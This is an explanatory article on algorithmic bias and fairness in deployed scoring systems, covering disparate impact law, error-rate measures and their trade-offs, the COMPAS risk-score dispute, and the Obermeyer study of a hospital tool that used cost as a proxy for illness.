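# Bias and fairness failures in deployed AI systems, and why ethics review comes late

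## What bias, fairness and ethics review mean

Algorithmic bias is a computer system's tendency to systematically disadvantage some groups of people without good reason. It arises in systems that score, sort or describe people. Banks use them to decide on loans, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, employers to screen job applications, and police forces to match faces. Large language models, which generate text after training on vast amounts of it, have since brought the same problem into everyday writing and advice. Researchers have studied algorithmic bias since the 1990s. The subject reached the general public in 2016, when reporters at the American news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS, a score that courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, was biased against Black people.

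Fairness is harder to define. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, counts dozens of senses of the English word and finds broad agreement only on a core of equality and non-discrimination. Ethics review means any organised check of a system for harm to people, from a short checklist to an audit by outsiders.

### When a difference is unfair

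In statistics, bias is a gap between an expected value and the true one, and the word implies no blame. It only gradually came to suggest wrongdoing. According to *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum were the first to address bias in computer systems explicitly, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They define a system as biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a workshop report, points out that both conditions have to hold. A bathroom scale that reads a kilogram heavy isn't biased in this sense, because its systematic error is unfair to nobody. Neither is a bank clerk who turns one customer away in a fit of temper, because the unfair treatment isn't systematic.

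A difference between groups does not settle whether a system is unfair. A program that recommends mammograms mostly to women treats the sexes very differently, for good reason. An accurate picture of the world can also do harm. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) give the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Search results that showed 5% women would be accurate but would also reinforce a stereotype. Suresh and Guttag leave the judgement to the people affected by the results, among others, and mention that Google had raised the proportion of women in its results.

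Some scholars object to the word "bias" altogether. Abeba Birhane reports in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that they see it as an abstract, comfortable name for racism or misogyny, which makes the harm look like an accident that nobody is responsible for. The objection has some merit, since every biased system has an owner. But "bias" also covers cases in which nobody intended harm, and the law has had a way of handling those cases for half a century.

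### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. These traits vary by country. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine, including pregnancy and maternity, religion or belief, and sexual orientation. The American list in the UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) includes genetic history and military service.

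Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when an employer hires a man because they dislike having women in the workplace. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. Leslie and colleagues give the example of a job advertisement for native English speakers, which excludes applicants of other nationalities however well they speak English. British lawyers call the two direct and indirect discrimination.

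The American doctrine of disparate impact took shape in a dispute at a North Carolina power plant. The Duke Power Company required a high-school diploma and a pass in two aptitude tests for any job above the lowest tier. Black applicants, whom the state had sent to inferior segregated schools, met these requirements far less often than white applicants. According to *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*, by the campaign group The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the company introduced the tests on the day that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal ban on job discrimination, took effect. The appeal court found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the workers. In the opinion, available in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), Chief Justice Burger observed that the company had never seriously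 studied whether the requirements related to the work, and that employees who did not meet them were performing satisfactorily. He wrote that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance.

Later courts made this into a test with three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows a statistically significant gap between the people selected and the people qualified and available for the job. Typically this means a gap that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.
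2. The employer then has to prove that the requirement is job-related.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to another method that would serve the employer's purpose with less harm to the group.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The British test similarly requires the organisation to show that its practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The British Act's definition of direct discrimination allows that defence only for age.

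All of this applies whether a person or a program does the selecting. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII, argues that the 1964 question of whether a test measures what the job requires still fits a machine that scores résumés. For software, disparate impact is usually the more useful idea, because a program has no intentions for a plaintiff to prove. Burrows's *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) defends the idea at a time when federal agencies were abandoning it. In July 2026 the Education Department stopped counting school policies with unequal effects as discrimination unless the school intends them, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has also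 given up such cases. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, it argues that claims without intent exceed its authority and in effect push companies into deciding by race. The 1991 amendment remains law even when an agency stops enforcing the standard.

### Denial and demeaning portrayal

Most legal cases concern allocative harm, in which a system withholds a good such as a loan, a job, medical care or liberty. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays people. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) cites studies of search engines that returned more pictures of men than of women for "doctor", and pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". These results did harm by shaping what people thought, though nobody lost a job directly because of them.

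One system can do both kinds of harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) quotes a finding that online advertisements containing the word "arrest" appeared more often beside searches for first names that suggest a Black person than for names that suggest a white one. Suresh and Guttag reason that the harm is allocative if a lender sees such an advertisement and turns the applicant down. Even if no lender sees it, the advertisement spreads the stereotype to everyone who searched.

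Of the two, portrayal is much harder to measure, partly because researchers define it loosely. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the literature for using "harm" to mean both what a system produces and what the output does to people. It separates these meanings and redefines three familiar forms of harm. Stereotyping presents a group's members as alike and as different from everyone else, and treats those who lack the supposed trait as less genuine members. A stereotype can be flattering. Demeaning sets a group apart in a way that lowers its standing, without claiming anything about who truly belongs to it. Erasure denies a difference that matters to people, such as by claiming that bisexuality does not exist.

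### Counting errors

The results of allocative decisions can be counted. Suppose a lender tests a scoring system on the records of 1,000 past borrowers, 200 of whom failed to repay. The system flags 250 borrowers as bad risks, and 150 of those did fail to repay.

| | Failed to repay | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

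The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted (here 200 of 1,000, or 20%). Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (150 of 250, or 60%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses (50 of 200, or 25%). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags (100 of 800, or 12.5%).

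Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both count the same 100 borrowers who were flagged but repaid. These borrowers make up 40% of the people flagged and 12.5% of the people who repaid. A lender may prefer to quote the smaller number and a borrower's lawyer the larger, and both figures are correct. Overall accuracy is less informative than either measure. The system gets 850 of the 1,000 cases right, or 85%, but a system that flagged nobody would score 80%.

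Scoring systems of this kind usually produce a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system flags a person. (In face recognition it is the score above which the system reports a match.) Moving it trades one kind of error for the other. With the same borrowers, the lender might see something like this:

| Threshold | Flagged | Flagged who failed to repay | Precision | False negative rate | False positive rate |
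|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 400 | 180 | 45% | 10% | 27.5% |
| Original | 250 | 150 | 60% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Higher | 120 | 96 | 80% | 52% | 3% |

With the higher threshold, the lender approves nearly all the good borrowers but also more than half of the bad ones. Which row is best depends on how much harm each error does and who bears it, and that question has no technical answer. The lender loses money on a missed default, while a wrongful refusal harms the applicant.

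A bias audit measures how a system's outputs or errors differ between groups, largely by calculating such figures for each group separately. Overall figures can hide these differences. Suppose the 800 people who repaid were 400 men and 400 women, and 20 of the men and 80 of the women were flagged. The overall false positive rate is still 12.5%, but it is 5% for men and 20% for women.

### Three sources of bias

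An audit can reveal a gap like that without revealing its cause. Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted the causes into three types. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the system. It can enter by design or despite good intentions. The 1996 workshop report cites research in which software designers unknowingly wrote programs that suited boys better than girls. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools and from trying to put human affairs into a form a computer can handle, for instance by expressing a quality as a number. The report's example is a computerised punch-card voting system whose layout and lengthy written directions led less educated voters to spoil their ballots. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their values differ from those the designers had in mind. For example, American educational software that rewards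 competition may work well until a school gives it to children whose culture values cooperation.

The scheme is still in use. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a legal study, finds that emergent bias describes machine learning almost perfectly, because existing and technical biases can merge there into results that keep changing. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper, calls the scheme a good starting point but too coarse for present purposes, because a single case can fall under two headings. For example, when a service fails people who have had little access to technology, the cause is both an existing inequality and a mismatch between the actual users and the ones the designers expected. The objection is fair, and it matters in practice because anyone repairing the service needs to know which decision to revisit.

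### From choosing a problem to daily use

Those decisions come in a rough order. An organisation chooses a problem, such as losses on loans, and then a prediction target, which is the recorded quantity the model will learn to predict, such as cost or arrest. It gathers data, trains a model, tests it on held-back cases, launches the system with some threshold, and uses it daily. Often one organisation, the developer, builds the system and another, the deployer, uses it on people.

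Suresh and Guttag show how bias can enter at almost any of these points. The target may be a poor stand-in for what matters, as when arrests are used to measure crime or painkiller prescriptions to measure pain. The data may leave people out. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image software, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on it did worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. The data may also contain a proxy, which reveals a protected trait indirectly, as a postcode can reveal race. In training, a single model may blur differences between groups that need separate treatment, such as men and women whose symptoms differ for the same disease. Testing will then miss the fault if the test set has the same gaps as the training data.

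Two further problems arise in daily use. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a computer's output over other evidence, so an official who could overrule the system rarely does. A feedback loop occurs when a system's decisions produce data that later seem to confirm them. If a program sends more police officers to one district, they will record more arrests there, and the next version of the program will learn from those arrests.

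The remedy for bias depends on the stage at which it enters, as Suresh and Guttag illustrate with two imaginary engineers. One builds a smile detector with a higher false negative rate for women and fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. The other tries the same approach with a hiring model that rates women poorly, but it doesn't help. The hiring model was trained on people's ratings of past candidates, so collecting more data only added more of the same ratings. The fault lay in the prediction target, which the engineer had chosen before collecting the extra data.

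Bano and Zowghi (2026), researchers at CSIRO, the Australian science agency, also argue that in real systems people make the decisions that matter long before a model produces any output. They reviewed reported AI incidents by hand and found that almost half involved a problem of diversity or inclusion, with causes at several stages, from training data to design and deployment. The figure covers only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so it cannot be applied to AI systems in general.

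### Forms of ethics review, and what counts as late

Reviews differ in who carries them out and how much can still be changed when they begin. The table shows the usual pattern, but every row has exceptions.

| Form | Who does it | Usual stage | What can still change cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The project team | Any stage, often data work to testing | Depends on when the team starts |
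| Impact assessment | The deployer, sometimes the developer | Before the decision to build or buy | Almost everything, if nobody has built the system yet |
| Launch review | An ethics team, lawyers or managers | Between testing and launch | Threshold, instructions, scope of use |
| Internal audit | Company staff outside the project | Testing, or after launch | Threshold, sometimes the training |
| Outside audit | Hired auditors, academics, journalists, regulators | After launch | Little, short of repair or withdrawal |

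A checklist is a set of questions that a team answers about its own work, such as the bias self-assessment that Leslie and colleagues recommend. Teams can also write datasheets, which record where a dataset came from, and model cards, which describe a finished model, so that others can check the facts.

An impact assessment is a written forecast of whom a system could hurt and how. British public bodies have a legal duty of this sort. Before they go ahead with an AI system, they must consider its likely effect on people with protected characteristics, and afterwards they must monitor its actual effect. The duty also covers contractors who develop or use AI to deliver a public function. It is designed to apply early, but when an authority buys a finished product, even a review at the start of its project comes after the developer has chosen the prediction target and the data, perhaps for another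 customer.

In a launch review, people with some say over release examine a system that is nearly ready. In larger companies they may belong to an ethics team, often called a responsible AI team, whose job is to find and reduce such harms. Auditors measure what a system does. Those inside the company can look at the data and the model before launch. Outside auditors often have only the outputs, so they have to wait until the system is running, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

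An ethics review is late if it starts after the organisation has chosen the problem, the prediction target and the data. A review at launch is therefore late, even though the system has not yet harmed anyone. The reviewers can change the threshold in an afternoon, but to change the target they would have to persuade whoever is paying for the project to return to its second stage, with new data, new training and a missed release date. How often teams start reviews this late is a separate empirical question.

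Early review cannot catch everything, since emergent bias by definition appears only in use. At the 1995 workshop that Friedman and colleagues describe, participants recommended that designers discuss a system early with the people it would affect, including those with records in it. They also recommended keeping a log of biases, as programmers keep a log of bugs, because the participants expected some biases to come to light only after the first release.

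## Measures of fairness that cannot all be met

Anyone who runs a bias audit has to decide which rates should be equal across groups. In 2016 ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS examined the same scores for the same defendants and reached opposite conclusions about bias because they compared different rates. Researchers then proved that almost no score could satisfy both standards. Philosophers still disagree about which standard fairness requires.

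### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a product of Northpointe, now called equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered its questionnaire, and the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The questionnaire does not ask about race. Most of the 137 inputs that critics often attribute to the COMPAS formula concern a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*.

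ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters matched names and birth dates to court records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets, and had enough follow-up for 7,214 people. They treated medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending because Northpointe's guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores.

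| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score, while white defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than Black ones to have a low score. ProPublica illustrated the pattern with two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black teenager with four juvenile misdemeanours, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. She scored 8 and did not reoffend. Vernon Prater, a white man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted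 a third, scored 3 and later committed grand theft.

Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

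In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the charge of bias by pointing to precision. Of the people with a medium or high score, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white ones reoffended, so the label meant nearly the same risk for both groups. A closely related property is calibration, which means that people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Four researchers writing in The Washington Post (2016) found that this held, roughly, at each of the ten scores. They also confirmed ProPublica's finding, with false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white ones.

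COMPAS does less well by Northpointe's standard when the groups compared are men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. A judge who read a high score the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

These analyses rest on data that ProPublica compiled. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in the two-year files, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. The conflict between the two standards does not depend on those percentages.

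### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova showed that any three of a group's base rate, precision, false positive rate and false negative rate determine the fourth.

1. In this group, pN people have the outcome. The system misses some of them and correctly flags the rest, which makes pN × (1 − false negative rate) people.
2. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − precision)/precision people wrongly. At 60% precision, for example, it flags two people wrongly for every three it flags correctly.
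3. The people without the outcome number (1 − p)N. Dividing the wrongly flagged people by this number gives the false positive rate.

N cancels out, which leaves:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

The lender in the previous section had a base rate of 20%, precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 25%, so the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 12.5%, which matches the table there. Suppose the lender also serves a second group of 1,000 borrowers, 400 of whom fail to repay. The system has the same precision for this group, so it works equally well by Northpointe's standard. It also misses the same share of defaulters, so it catches 300 of the 400. With two wrong flags for every three right ones, it also flags 200 of the 600 people who repay. The false positive rate for this group is therefore 33.3%, and a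 borrower who would repay is 2.7 times as likely to be turned away in the second group as in the first.

In Broward County, if COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white ones, the difference in base rates alone would have raised the false positive rate from 23% for white defendants to 38% for Black defendants. The actual rate for Black defendants was higher still, mainly because COMPAS missed fewer of those who reoffended.

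The lender can make any two of the three measures equal, but then the third has to differ. Chouldechova lists the options, which look like this for the second group:

| | Precision | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, for comparison | 60% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Second group, unequal false positive rate | 60% | 25% | 33.3% |
| Second group, unequal false negative rate | 60% | 72% | 12.5% |
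| Second group, unequal precision | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |

If the lender lets the false negative rate differ, it will miss nearly three quarters of the defaulters in the second group. Chouldechova calculates that the same choice would have raised COMPAS's false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%. She thinks unequal precision may be the best option in some cases. A lender could choose that option by setting a different threshold for each group. But then 40% of the people it turned away in the first group would have repaid, compared with 20% in the second, and borrowers in the first group could fairly complain that the lender held them to a stricter standard. Separate thresholds for each race also look like disparate treatment. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that American law restricts this use of race less than developers commonly assume.

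Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who receive a given score, that same share has the outcome. For example, 30% of the borrowers who score 0.3 fail to repay.
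- **Balance for the positive class:** the people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** the people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. According to the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, meaning everyone who has the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

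Calibration means that the lender's scores in each group add up to the number of people who default, which is 200 in the first group and 400 in the second. Balance requires defaulters to have the same average score in both groups. If that average is 0.5, defaulters in the first group account for 100 of the 200 points, leaving 100 for the 800 good borrowers, who average 0.125. In the second group, defaulters account for 200 of the 400 points, leaving 200 for the 600 good borrowers, who average 0.333. Raising the defaulters' average narrows the gap between good borrowers in the two groups, but the gap closes only when defaulters average 1 and good borrowers 0.

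If base rates are equal across groups, the three conditions can all be met, but the scores may still be useless. The lender could give every borrower the base rate as a score, which would meet all three conditions without helping it distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones. The theorem also applies no matter who or what produces the scores, so a court that replaced software with judges' own risk estimates would face the same constraint.

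### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

One way out of the conflict is to deny that both standards are requirements of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden takes this way. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a coin with its chance of landing heads printed on it, and who then go at random into one of two rooms. A program reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 0.5. Suppose that the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply:

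| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The program does not use room assignments, and no other program could be expected to predict as well. Yet both error rates and the precision differ between the rooms, even though the base rates are equal. Of eleven statistical criteria that scholars have proposed, the program satisfies only calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness but are not unfair in themselves. He thinks calibration may be a requirement of fairness, because without it the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups.

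The error rates differ because Room A holds mostly clear cases and Room B holds close calls. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), by Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, makes the general point that even when a decision-maker holds everyone to the same threshold, error rates depend on how people's risks are distributed on either side of it. A gap in error rates therefore reflects those distributions more than the quality of the decisions. An earlier paper by Corbett-Davies and others, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), used the Broward County data to show that forcing the rates to be equal can substantially reduce public safety.

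People differ from coins in relevant ways. Hedden concedes that nobody has oppressed people for being in Room A and that the room doesn't influence the coins, whereas race affects both how people are treated and what ends up in their records. Defendants also have no label stating their chance of reoffending, so it has to be estimated from what other people with similar records did. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that she wrote with three colleagues. They argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

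Hellman's position is between the two camps. She agrees that unequal errors do not amount to unfairness, but considers the ratio of false positives to false negatives an important reason to suspect it, because it reflects which mistake a system tends to make. COMPAS erred towards caution with Black defendants, for whom its false positive rate was 1.6 times its false negative rate, and towards leniency with white defendants, for whom its false positive rate was about half its false negative rate.

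Calibration also has weaknesses. If the lender ignored income and savings and gave everyone in the second group a score of 0.4, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 40% of that group default. With a threshold of 0.3, it would then refuse all 600 good borrowers in the group. Hedden allows for this because he treats calibration as at most one requirement among several. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that it is a requirement at all. He argues that in ordinary hiring nobody thinks a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

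A more practical objection is that the recorded base rates may themselves reflect unequal policing. Suppose that 60% of both groups in Broward County had reoffended, and that police had caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The records would then show base rates of 51% and 39%, as they do. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened. If it did, a score calibrated to arrests would overstate the risk that Black defendants pose relative to white ones. Chouldechova acknowledges the problem, noting that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI statistics she cites. The objection weakens Northpointe's defence more than Hedden's argument, which concerns what fairness would require if the outcomes were known.

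Hedden's narrow claim, that an error gap alone does not prove a score unfair, still holds after these replies. But his claim is about predictions, and defendants are affected by the decisions courts base on them. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between the groups by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If penalties ranged from no jail time to twelve months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts. Hedden responds that the unfairness in such cases may lie in the policy or the society around it, and that the remedy may belong there too. A court could keep the same score but use it differently.

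### How close to equal is close enough

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few organisations need. Kleinberg and colleagues did prove an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have nearly equal base rates. However, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found in *The Possibility of Fairness* that there is still considerable room to meet fairness conditions approximately.

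They allowed precision and both error rates to differ by up to five percentage points between groups. They took five real datasets, covering exam results, loans, diabetes and American census data, and split them by traits such as sex, race or parents' education, which gave 32 combinations of outcome and trait. For each combination, they used a solver to look for a list of people that met all three limits without any loss of precision. In 29 of the 32 cases, the solver found such a list for at least one list length. Sometimes every length worked, as with Taiwanese borrowers, among whom 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted.

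The size of the gap in base rates did not alone determine whether near-equality was possible. No list achieved it for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. For long journeys to work in New York, the gap was slightly wider, with base rates for racial groups ranging from 49% to 69%, but lists containing anywhere from 5% to 55% of the people achieved it. Near-equality is easier when base rates are close to 50%. It also tends to be easier when a system flags few people, because those at the top of a good ranking are the clearest cases and precision is higher.

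This result shows only that a suitable list existed, because the solver used everyone's true outcome to find it. Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model that would find such a list without knowing the outcomes, and their datasets did not include COMPAS. By Chouldechova's formula, with white defendants' rates unchanged, COMPAS could have stayed within five points on all three measures if its precision for Black defendants had been 64%, its false negative rate 53% and its false positive rate 28%. It would then have missed more than half of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%, though supporters of the change could reply that it already missed 48% of the white defendants who reoffended.

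A five-point margin can also allow a large relative difference. At the higher threshold in the previous section, the lender had a precision of 80%, a false negative rate of 52% and a false positive rate of 3%. With the same precision and false negative rate, the second group's false positive rate would be 8%. This five-point gap is just inside the limit, but a good borrower in the second group is 2.7 times as likely to be turned away. Whoever sets the limit therefore also has to choose whether to subtract the rates or divide them.

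### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends partly on what happens to the people a system flags. If a high score keeps people in jail, the false positive rate matters because those wrongly flagged are jailed needlessly. If it brings help, such as tutoring for a pupil who might fail, the concern is the false negative rate, since the people missed go without help they needed. Courts, like the lender, also have to weigh one error against the other. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, though a defendant in jail awaiting trial might well put the figure lower.

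Comparing groups also leaves out some complaints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about how a system treats one person relative to another, from non-comparative ones, about what it owes each person. COMPAS has a separate score for violent offences. Only 20% of the people it rated medium or high risk committed a violent offence within two years, and the figure was low for both races. Someone held in jail because of that score could object to it even if every rate had been equal for both races.

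Statistics can show the disadvantages of each choice and who would bear them, but choosing is a value judgement, and often nobody makes it deliberately. A developer who trains a score to be as accurate as possible and applies one threshold to everyone will usually produce unequal error rates wherever risks differ between groups, and so has in effect sided with Northpointe. Developers who equate fairness with accuracy may not notice that they have taken a side. The choice also has to come before testing, because testers need to know which rates to compare and how large a gap counts as a failure. Broward County had been scoring defendants for years by the time ProPublica published its figures. Bell and colleagues recommend that organisations settle the permitted gap in advance, with the people affected and experts in the field.

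## Predicting the wrong thing

Error rates and calibration compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so they can't show that an organisation recorded the wrong outcome. A model can predict its target equally well for every group and still be unfair if the target is a poor stand-in for what its users care about. The mismatch does most harm when it varies between groups. If medical spending understated every patient's illness by a tenth, a hospital that ranked patients by cost would still rank them by need. The ranking goes wrong when spending understates illness more for one group than for another. Researchers call this label bias, because "label" is another word for the prediction target.

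### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to pick patients, on the assumption that the sickest will benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used. The researchers had the tool's inputs, outputs and prediction target, as well as the patients' medical records, whereas outsiders usually see only a commercial tool's outputs.

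The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the tool used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict what each patient would cost in the coming year. The hospital automatically marked the top 3% for enrolment. It referred anyone above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether the programme would help.

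The score was well calibrated as a forecast of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The score was a poor measure of illness. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

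Spending explains the difference. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients, so a model that forecasts cost correctly has to score them lower. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poorer patients find it harder to use care, even when they have insurance, because of transport, work or children. Race also affects how patients and doctors deal with each other. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. The hospital's Black patients had lower bills for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher ones for emergency visits and dialysis.

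A bias audit that compared only selection rates would have missed all this. Black patients were much sicker on average than white patients, with 1.9 active illnesses to 1.2, and the tool did not select them as often as their illness warranted. But because they made up 12% of the records and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, the tool might have seemed to favour them.

To estimate the shortfall, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly presents the increase as the result of changing the target from cost to illness. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict, and gave the vacated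 places only to Black patients.

Retraining had a smaller but still large effect. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and tested them on patients left out of training. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Prediction target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
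|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the prediction target from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The models otherwise performed similarly, so anyone looking at overall accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one target to another.

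After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated it on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients there had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. In an experiment on existing records, the researchers and the developer kept the tool's data, inputs and training method but changed what it predicted from cost to an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The researchers hoped to build the improvement into a later version of the product.

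### The case for cost

The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the tool as Impact Pro, which the insurance group UnitedHealth sells to hospitals through its subsidiary Optum. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". It said the program also uses more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in care that doctors can then address.

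Cost is the right target for some purposes, such as setting insurance premiums. It was also the standard target in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But one formal response to a Society study pointed out that the study concerned underwriting and payment, and that the use of such models in care management needed a separate investigation.

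A hospital deciding who should see a nurse has to work out who needs help. Total cost is a weak target even if the hospital only wants to save money, because care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home. The hospital would do better to look for patients with avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs found more of them than the total-cost model did, and it selected about 50% more Black patients. UnitedHealth's defence is sound for budgeting but doesn't justify using the score to choose patients for care.

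The doctors did not make up for the score's bias either, although they received clinical information along with the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random from among those with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and enrolling those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

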